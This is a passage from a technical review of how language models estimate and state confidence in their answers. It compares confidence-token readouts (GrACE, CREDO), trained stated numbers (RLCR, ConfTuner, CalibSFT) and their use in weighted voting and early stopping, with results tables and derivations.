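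The most likely explanation is that the probe used to produce the targets worked much better than the one in the comparison. ActCab's original results also suggest this. Liu and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.195 for the same model and dataset, though their prompts contained 15 worked examples and they sampled the answers. A well-trained probe might therefore perform closer to GrACE than the tables suggest. It would also be just as fast, since the model has already computed the hidden states that the probe reads.

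The comparison is also between trained and prompted methods. GrACE, Apricot, ActCab and Platt scaling all use labelled answers, while P(True) and the stated percentage don't. The experiment doesn't include self-consistency or a model trained to state its confidence in words, so it can't show that a special token is better than training a model to state a number.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

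Labelled questions rarely match the ones users will ask. The researchers therefore trained GrACE, Apricot and ActCab for Llama 2 on TriviaQA and tested them on SciQ, and vice versa. The table gives averages over the two test sets.

| Method | ECE: same dataset | ECE: other dataset | AUROC: same dataset | AUROC: other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | 0.101 | 0.151 | 0.818 | 0.658 |
| ActCab | 0.072 | 0.173 | 0.581 | 0.554 |
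| GrACE | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.860 | 0.821 |

Apricot lost most of its ability to rank answers on the other dataset, where its AUROC was slightly below the 0.673 that sequence likelihood reached without any training. One would expect this if Apricot mainly learns which topics are hard, because a new dataset has new topics.

GrACE lost only 0.039 and stayed far ahead of the untrained methods on AUROC. This is the best evidence that GrACE learns something general about the model's own answers, and it weakens the objection that trained methods have an unfair advantage, since GrACE had seen no labels from the dataset it was tested on. Its calibration suffered more, with an average ECE of 0.102 on the same two datasets, compared with 0.086 for P(True), though P(True) ranked the answers poorly.

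The change of dataset was fairly small, because both sets consist of short factual questions. The paper does not test whether a confidence token trained on trivia works on mathematics, code or long answers.

### Changing the token

Three variants show which parts of the design matter. All of them used Llama 2 on TriviaQA.

| Version | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrACE | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.842 |
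| Ten tokens, one for each confidence level | 0.103 | 0.202 | 0.772 |
| Token before the answer | 0.105 | 0.263 | 0.557 |
| Token included in the ordinary fine-tuning loss | 0.128 | 0.193 | 0.812 |

In the version with ten tokens, the model writes one of them after its answer, and each stands for a fixed confidence from 0.05 to 0.95. This is much like stating a number, except that the model has been trained to do it. For the same model and dataset, the untrained stated percentage had an AUROC of 0.509 and an ECE of 0.343. Training with ten tokens therefore accounts for about four fifths of GrACE's gain over the stated percentage in AUROC and more than nine tenths in ECE. Replacing the ten levels with a continuous readout accounts for the rest.

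When the token came before the answer, the score ranked answers little better than chance. The researchers conclude that the question alone does not reliably predict whether the answer will be right. That seems too strong, because Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) and Apricot both worked fairly well without using the answer. This variant's Brier score was worse than the 0.240 for a constant confidence score, so the training may have failed.

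Including the token in the fine-tuning loss made the model overconfident, as expected, but hardly affected the ranking.

### Weighted voting

Because the score takes little compute, it can help choose among several sampled answers. Each sample's vote counts in proportion to its confidence, as in Xiong and colleagues' formula for stated numbers, and the answer with the highest total wins. Suppose a model answers 12 three times, with confidences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and 15 once, with a confidence of 0.9. An ordinary vote picks 12 by three to one, but the weighted vote picks 15, with a total of 0.9 against 0.7 for 12.

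Weighting can therefore reject a wrong answer that most samples share, which ordinary self-consistency can't do. It can also let one wrong answer with a high score outweigh several correct ones, so the result depends on how well the score ranks different answers to the same question. The AUROCs in the main experiment don't measure this, because the model gave only one answer to each question.

### Early stopping

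Early stopping saves samples by having the software draw one answer at a time and stop as soon as an answer's confidence reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.8. If no answer reaches it within the budget, the software uses the weighted vote to choose. In the example, the software would return the answer 15 after two samples if it came second, but would need all four if it came last.

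The researchers tested both strategies with a budget of eight samples on ARC-Challenge and MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. They compared the strategies with two earlier ways to stop early. Adaptive self-consistency stops when the leading answer has a large enough share of the votes, and early-stopping self-consistency stops when the samples in a small batch largely agree. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of samples in brackets.

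| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, MathQA | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | Qwen2.5 7B, MathQA | Qwen2.5 7B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 79.6 (8) | 86.3 (8) | 85.0 (8) | 89.5 (8) |
| Adaptive self-consistency | 79.1 (4.35) | 85.9 (2.34) | 84.1 (3.79) | 88.7 (2.23) |
| Early-stopping self-consistency | 79.6 (6.06) | 86.3 (4.69) | 84.7 (5.08) | 89.3 (4.32) |
| GrACE, weighted vote | 81.8 (8) | 87.2 (8) | 88.3 (8) | 90.3 (8) |
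| GrACE, early stopping | 80.5 (4.48) | 87.2 (2.14) | 87.7 (3.87) | 90.1 (2.47) |

GrACE's early stopping used about as many samples as adaptive self-consistency and was more accurate in all four settings, by 1.3 to 3.6 points. It also beat the ordinary vote while using roughly half as many samples or fewer. For Llama on ARC, it used only one sample on 80% of the questions.

Some of the gains are small, such as 0.9 points on ARC, or nine questions out of 1,000. The researchers also don't specify whether the ordinary vote used the fine-tuned model or the original one. If it used the original, fine-tuning could explain part of the difference.

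The saving requires a fairly large amount of work up front. For this experiment, the researchers generated 16 responses to each of 2,000 training questions, so they had 32,000 responses to mark before training.

### Would another confidence score do as well?

The same two strategies work with any confidence score. The researchers tried P(True) and stated confidence with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Score | MathQA: ECE | AUROC | Weighted vote | Early stopping | ARC: ECE | AUROC | Weighted vote | Early stopping |
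|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.331 | 0.571 | 79.3 | 77.7 (6.78) | 0.430 | 0.562 | 86.2 | 86.0 (6.69) |
| Stated confidence | 0.230 | 0.672 | 81.1 | 73.3 (1.30) | 0.112 | 0.637 | 87.0 | 86.4 (1.73) |
| GrACE | 0.179 | 0.859 | 81.8 | 80.5 (4.48) | 0.031 | 0.870 | 87.2 | 87.2 (2.14) |

When used to weight votes, stated confidence raised accuracy on MathQA from 79.6% to 81.1% without any training, about two thirds of GrACE's improvement. That is surprisingly close given the large gap in AUROC. Voting requires only rough weights, and in many cases the samples probably agree anyway.

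Early stopping separated the scores more clearly. On MathQA, stated confidence reached only 73.3%, because the model was overconfident and the software usually accepted its first answer. P(True) was underconfident, so the software kept sampling.

But the comparison used the same threshold of 0.8 for every score, and stated confidence used less than a third as many samples as GrACE. A higher threshold for stated confidence would have made the software sample more often and probably improved accuracy. Since models state only a few different numbers, there may be no threshold that matches GrACE's balance between accuracy and number of samples, but the experiment doesn't settle this. On ARC, stated confidence was only 0.8 points less accurate than GrACE and used fewer samples.

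GrACE's own threshold is also an unreliable guide to the error rate. The researchers call GrACE risk-controlled, which would require answers with a confidence of 0.8 to be right about 80% of the time. On MathQA its ECE was 0.179, even though the training questions came from the same dataset. A user who needs a particular error rate should choose the threshold using held-out questions.

One example from the paper shows how the score can go wrong. The question asked how long five people would take to paint a house that ten people can paint in four days. The model correctly chose eight days in all four samples. Three samples got a confidence of about 0.99 and the fourth got 0.10. In the fourth, the model explained that the time would double but never wrote down the result. The researchers take this as evidence that the score reflects more than agreement between samples. That may well be true,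 but 0.10 is a bad estimate of whether the answer is right.

### How the answers were marked

In the experiments on TriviaQA and SciQ, software marked an answer as right if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.3. If the reference is "Robert Ballard", the wrong answer "Robert Smith" shares one of two words, so it scores 0.5 and passes. A correct twelve-word sentence that contains "Robert Ballard" scores 0.29 and fails. The prompt asked for the shortest possible guess, so correct answers should rarely fail for being too long, but wrong answers like "Robert Smith" can still pass.

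*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this method of marking against human judgement. On 200 answers from Mistral 7B, its agreement with people was 0.14, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o mini as a judge. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the figure for typical answers would be higher.

Changing how answers are marked can raise or lower the AUROC. On TriviaQA, using the language model as judge raised the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on average token probability, from 0.73 to 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.63 for Mistral 7B.

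This matters more for trained methods such as GrACE, Apricot and ActCab, which can learn to predict the marking software's mistakes because they are trained and tested on its marks. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answer length alone could rival complex error detectors, so there are simple patterns to learn. P(True) and stated confidence can't learn them this way because they aren't trained on the marks. Nobody knows how much of GrACE's lead comes from this effect, but marking the same answers again with a better judge would be an easy way to find out.

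### Larger models and closed models

All the models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Stated confidence tends to be poor in models of that size, and larger ones may need less help. GPT-4's stated confidence was already well calibrated on TriviaQA in 2023. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested confidence in automated marking and found the lowest average ECE of any model and method, 0.100, in the stated confidence of the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS without special training. A confidence token might still improve such a model, particularly in ranking answers, but GrACE's lead over stated percentages in small models may not carry over to larger ones.

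GrACE changes the model's weights, so only the developers of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 could apply it to that model. Training each model also requires a set of questions with known answers, which are easy to get for trivia but hard for open-ended advice.

### One score for the whole response

GrACE gives one score per response, so it can't show which claim in a biography is false or which step in a chain of reasoning is wrong. Zhang, Liu and Patras list this as a limitation and plan to address it. They also note that the score measures only factual correctness, so a response that leaves out something important can still get high confidence.

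## Is it better to train the stated number or a token readout?

The GrACE experiments did not settle whether training a special token works better than training a model to state a number. Most of the research on this question uses reasoning models, because their usual training does nothing to keep their confidence matched to their accuracy.

### Why rewarding correct answers isn't enough

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers software can check. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. A confident error gets the same 0 as "I don't know", so guessing with even a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining to answer. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so nothing lowers that confidence after an error.

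In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. Training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. Afterwards, the ECE was 0.37, the same as the error rate, and the AUROC was 0.50, as they would be if the model stated 100% every time. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed but the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding ECE to accuracy suggests that average confidence rose from about 0.93 to 1.00.

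This kind of training doesn't always raise confidence. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-8B's average confidence in mathematics stayed near 0.91 by the same estimate while its accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.71, so the model became less overconfident only because it got more answers right.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracts the squared error of that number from the reward. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

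$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.9² = −0.81. At 0.5, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when $q = p$, so the best policy is to state the true probability. That leaves $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the stated confidence is 0.6, and 0.27 if it is 0.9.

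The correctness term is essential because if the reward were only the negative squared error, a model could get the maximum of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods rewarding calibration alone had this loophole.

Not every proper scoring rule closes the loophole. Let $S(q, z)$ be the penalty and $\lambda$ the weight on correctness. With honest reports, a small increase in $p$ changes the expected reward at the rate

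$$\lambda - \bigl[S(p, 1) - S(p, 0)\bigr]$$

This has to stay positive, or a worse answer could earn more. For the squared error, the bracket equals $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a weight of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the bracket equals $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. It is 4.6 at $p = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed weight is large enough. With a weight of 1, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average when its confidence is reported honestly, while nonsense with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. Even with honest reporting, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less on average than nonsense.

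The proof covers the reward, not the training. It shows which behaviour earns the most, but a model may never find that behaviour.

### What RLCR achieved

The table compares RLCR with the ordinary correctness reward. For the model trained on correctness, it also shows two other confidence scores. One comes from a separate classifier the same size as the model, and the other is the average token probability of the final answer.

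| Training and confidence score | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated number | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness, stated number | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
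| RLCR, stated number | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The plain answer probability ranked answers there slightly better than RLCR's stated number did. On the other datasets, RLCR had the best calibration and ranking, though its ECE of 0.21 is still large.

RLCR did less well in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, it had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier, and both had an ECE of 0.10. Fine-tuning beforehand on 500 solutions, with analyses of what might be wrong with them, raised the AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

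RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. The model trained only on correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even when prompted to write the analysis.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) extended the reward to a model that states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The model loses reward for any gap between the two numbers when its answer is right, and for its confidence in the reasoning when its answer is wrong. With Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, this lowered the ECE on other subjects to 0.17, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, and raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but the AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely above chance.

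With the added penalties, a model does best by stating less than the true probability. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the best answer confidence for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is 0.48. This understatement may explain part of the lower ECE, since lower numbers help any model that is overconfident on unfamiliar subjects.

### Training the number tokens directly

Reinforcement learning tells a model how well the number it wrote turned out, but not how a different number would have done. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by training on all the possible numbers at once. The model answers a question, and software then reads the probability $q_i$ of each number token $i$ from 0 to $N$ (for percentages, $N = 100$) at the place where the confidence belongs. The loss, called the tokenised Brier score, is the average squared error over those probabilities:

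$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \Bigl(z - \frac{i}{N}\Bigr)^2$$

Suppose the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "60" a probability of 0.3. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.675. If it is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.055. Training after a wrong answer shifts probability from "90" to "60" and towards even lower numbers.

The researchers prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The method requires only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, without repeated sampling or a target confidence. They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on HotpotQA, GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA. The table gives the ECE of the stated number.

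| Model | HotpotQA: before | HotpotQA: after | Other four: before | Other four: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |

ConfTuner had a lower average ECE than two earlier training methods on all three models, and it also improved the ranking of answers. The gains were uneven, as Qwen2.5 remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA and its ECE on GSM8K did not change. The training carried over to a format it had not used, with confidence stated as "high", "medium" or "low" also ranking answers better than it did with the earlier methods.

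### Earlier confidence tokens

Readouts from special tokens predate all of this work. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) added one token for "confident" and one for "unconfident". They had a model answer its training questions, put the confident token after right answers and the unconfident token after wrong ones, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They didn't train it to produce the text of the wrong answers, so it learned to label its errors without learning to repeat them. The confidence score is the probability of the confident token divided by the sum of both tokens' probabilities.

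The score determined which questions Llama 3 8B sent to the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, the pair matched the large model's accuracy when the small model sent 39% of the questions. To reach the same accuracy, it had to send 90% when the score was replaced by the answer's token probability after ordinary fine-tuning, and all of them when it was replaced by an untrained stated number.

The same score worked poorly as a probability. Its Brier score on MMLU was 0.320, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. Chuang and colleagues conclude that good calibration and good routing are different things. This is fair because routing only needs a ranking. But the share of questions passed on also depends on the small model's accuracy, and the training improved only the small model. The share also depended on the training data, rising to 70% for MMLU when the researchers trained the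 tokens on OpenBookQA, a science test.

### The case against stated numbers

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026) introduces CREDO, a method for using these tokens in reinforcement learning. It also makes three objections to confidence numbers that a model samples as text.

Sampling adds random error. If a model's number varies around an average $\bar{q}$ with variance $v$, its expected squared distance from any target $t$ is

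$$\mathbb{E}[(q - t)^2] = (\bar{q} - t)^2 + v$$

If a model writes 0.9 half the time and 0.7 the other half, its stated confidence has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01. Even if 0.8 is exactly right, that variance makes its expected Brier score 0.01 worse than if it always wrote 0.8. This effect is probably small in practice. When Damani and colleagues sampled several analyses of the same answer from an RLCR model, most of the stated numbers were close together, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly.

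A model can avoid the random error by always writing the same number in the same situation. That wouldn't matter if different situations got different numbers, but the trained models used only a few. RLCR's stated numbers took 15 distinct values in mathematics and 12 in code, while CREDO's readout took 372 and 932. Right and wrong answers often shared a stated number, so no cut-off could separate them.

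The remaining objection to training the stated number is that the reward doesn't indicate which way to change it. If the model writes 0.9 and the answer is wrong, RLCR gives a reward of −0.81, but the model has to sample a lower number before training can show that it gets a higher reward. A readout $c$ is a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can use the gradient of its squared error. If $c$ is 0.9 for the same wrong answer, the derivative with respect to $c$ is 2 × (0.9 − 0) = 1.8, which is positive, so lowering $c$ reduces the error.

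ConfTuner is a partial counterexample, because it trains stated numbers but still uses an exact derivative. This works because each number is a single token. If a number spanned several tokens, the exact derivative would require a sum over every string the model could have written. So the objection applies to learning from sampled numbers, and only partly to stated confidence in general.

### How CREDO works

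1. The model writes a solution and an answer, followed by a short analysis of what could be wrong, and then reaches a slot for its confidence.
2. Software reads the logits of two reserved tokens at the slot, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes $c = \sigma(z_H - z_L)$. This is the formula for P(True), with the new tokens in place of "True" and "False".
3. Training moves $c$ towards a target halfway between the answer's own mark and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the question. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.
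4. Reinforcement learning trains the answers as usual, but gives more weight to attempts where the readout and the outcome disagree, such as confident errors.

The mixed target makes training steadier but introduces a bias, because it pulls every score towards the question's average. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, on a question the model gets right half the time, the ideal readout under this target is 0.725.

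### Reading the other models' digits

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each method and compared them on seven math and four code tests. They included DCPO, which scores the answer and the stated number separately during training. They also recomputed the other methods' stated numbers from the probabilities of the digits, as Merdjanovska and colleagues did without any training. The averages below come from three training runs.

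| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated number | 0.706 | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.581 | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| Correctness reward, digits weighted | 0.706 | 0.192 | 0.864 | 0.581 | 0.155 | 0.833 |
| RLCR, stated number | 0.682 | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.553 | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| RLCR, digits weighted | 0.682 | 0.163 | 0.852 | 0.553 | 0.080 | 0.818 |
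| DCPO, stated number | 0.722 | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.576 | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| DCPO, digits weighted | 0.722 | 0.188 | 0.858 | 0.576 | 0.152 | 0.849 |
| CREDO, readout | 0.752 | 0.103 | 0.933 | 0.600 | 0.064 | 0.850 |

Weighting the digits by their probabilities raised the AUROC in every case. With this readout, the model trained only on correctness ranked answers better than RLCR's stated number did. On code, DCPO's weighted digits ranked answers as well as CREDO did. Much of the apparent weakness of stated confidence therefore comes from reducing the digit probabilities to a single number, which loses information.

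CREDO kept a clear lead in ranking in mathematics and had the lowest ECE in both subjects. Re-reading the digits hardly changed the ECE, because training had already set the general level of the numbers. CREDO was also better calibrated when the researchers tested each model on the subject it had not trained on. When trained on mathematics and tested on code, CREDO had an ECE of 0.138, against 0.228 for RLCR.

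A simpler design came close to CREDO in mathematics. In a single training run, the researchers added a small separate output to the model trained on correctness, and trained that output only to predict whether each answer was right. In mathematics it had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.094 and 0.933 for CREDO in the same run. The gap was wider on code, where its ECE was 0.125 and CREDO's was 0.052. So most of the improvement in mathematics came from training a readout on right and wrong answers, and didn't require reserved tokens or a new kind of reinforcement learning.

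The separate output was less accurate than CREDO, at 0.702 against 0.753. Much of CREDO's advantage came from putting more weight on surprising outcomes. Without that weighting, its accuracy in mathematics was 0.721, about the same as DCPO's.

The researchers also trained a version that kept stated numbers and applied the direct derivative to the average of their digits. Its AUROC in mathematics was 0.671, far below the 0.864 from digits with no confidence training. They take this as evidence for the special tokens, but training made the score worse, so something else may have gone wrong. ConfTuner's results also suggest that training number tokens can work.

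### Repairing the stated number first

Another paper from September 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, attributes the problem to the numbers models state before any confidence training. At that point, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B each stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states, so a model that rarely states low numbers gets little feedback on them.

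The effect follows from the mathematics of the softmax. If the model writes number $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the expected push on that number's logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i (u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for the number and $J$ is the average over all of them. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model chooses between 0.95 and 0.30. If it writes 0.30 only 1% of the time, the push towards 0.30 is 0.004. If it writes both equally often, the push is 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

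During RLCR training, the model's ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The trained model was 39 points less accurate on MinervaMath, which has harder scientific problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

The proposed repair, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and record the share that are right.
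2. Replace the confidence in each response with a target halfway between that share and the response's own mark. If 30 of the 50 are right, right responses get 0.80 and wrong ones 0.30.
3. Draw equally many responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. Train the confidence tokens on all of these responses, but the reasoning and the answer only on the right ones.

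The researchers tried this with five reinforcement learning methods on eight mathematics tests and eight tests in other areas. On average, calibration, ranking and accuracy improved for every method in both groups. The table shows two of the methods.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other areas: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
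| RLCR after CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| DCPO after CalibSFT | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

A model trained with RLCR stated about 16 different confidence values on a typical mathematics test without CalibSFT and 87 with it. Stated numbers therefore don't have to collapse to a few values, which removes one objection to them.

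Outside mathematics, fine-tuning alone lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, but the later reinforcement learning raised it above its original value. ECE also got worse on some easy tests. On DROP, a reading test, DCPO's ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.136 while its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.76. The original ECE was low because the stated number was close to a constant that happened to match the model's accuracy. The repair also takes a lot of computation, since the researchers generated more than 1.8 million responses to build the training set.

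### An experiment that failed first

The choice of training examples can decide whether a model learns to state low confidence at all. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to teach this to Gemma 3 4B, with a plan registered in advance. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. (This is a success rate, which requires an answer key, and not agreement between samples.)

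Under the plan, the training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on errors. This removed 893 questions, most of them with the lowest label, so nearly all the remaining labels were high. The AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The project should have stopped at that point under the registered rules.

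Removing the filter and using all 2,000 questions raised the AUROC to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the first token's probabilities. A control with shuffled labels stayed at 0.501, so the content of the labels mattered. The result needs replication because the filter was removed only after the filtered version failed.

The rescued model had learned to state almost only two numbers, 5% (on 494 of the 1,000 test questions) and 95% (on 498). It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second, so both numbers were 17 to 18 points too extreme. The training labels were also mostly at the extremes, because the model had got either none or all ten answers right on 85% of the training questions. CalibSFT addresses this problem with equal draws, which cut the share of stated numbers at the extremes from 76% to 14% in its own test.

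Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. Training on wrong answers can't be the main reason, since the filtered version lost as much without them.

Before any of this training, a linear probe on Gemma's hidden states at the end of the answer had reached an AUROC of 0.805, and 0.837 at a middle layer. Even the improved stated number was less informative than this simple readout of the untrained model.

### The repaired number against the readout

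No study has compared CREDO with a stated number after CalibSFT under the same conditions. But both studies trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of mathematics problems and shared four tests: MATH-500 and the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Across these tests, the stated number from RLCR after CalibSFT had a lower average ECE than CREDO's readout, 0.100 against 0.120. The readout had a higher AUROC on three of them: 0.93 against 0.90 on MATH-500, 0.96 against 0.92 on AIME 2024, and 0.97 against 0.92 on AIME 2026.

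The training and sampling settings differed, so small gaps mean little. Still, the comparison suggests that a well-trained stated number can be as well calibrated as a readout, though the readout is still better at ranking. Weighting the digits of the repaired number would probably shrink that advantage, but neither paper tried it.

### Who can see a readout?

A readout exists only in the model's probabilities. The text in CREDO's confidence slot is one of two tokens, meaning "more likely right than not" or the opposite, so readouts of 0.55 and 0.95 would usually look the same to a reader. Users of GPT-6.2 and other models without log-probabilities couldn't see the difference directly. They could estimate the readout by sampling the slot repeatedly and counting how often each token appears, but if the true readout were 0.8, an estimate from ten samples would typically be off by about 0.13.

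A developer can solve this by having software print the readout as a percentage. Rounding to whole numbers still leaves 101 values and loses almost no precision. The printed figure can then be passed along like any other text, including to a person, another model or a later turn of the same conversation. But the developer has to choose to show it, and it doesn't change the surrounding prose, which could still include the word "definitely" when the printed figure is 40%.

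A trained stated number works without the developer's help. People can read it, and software with access to log-probabilities can weight its digits by their probabilities to rank answers more finely. For DCPO on code, this weighting raised the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.849 with no further training. The gain may be smaller after ConfTuner, whose loss pushes all the probability onto one number and so leaves less to average.
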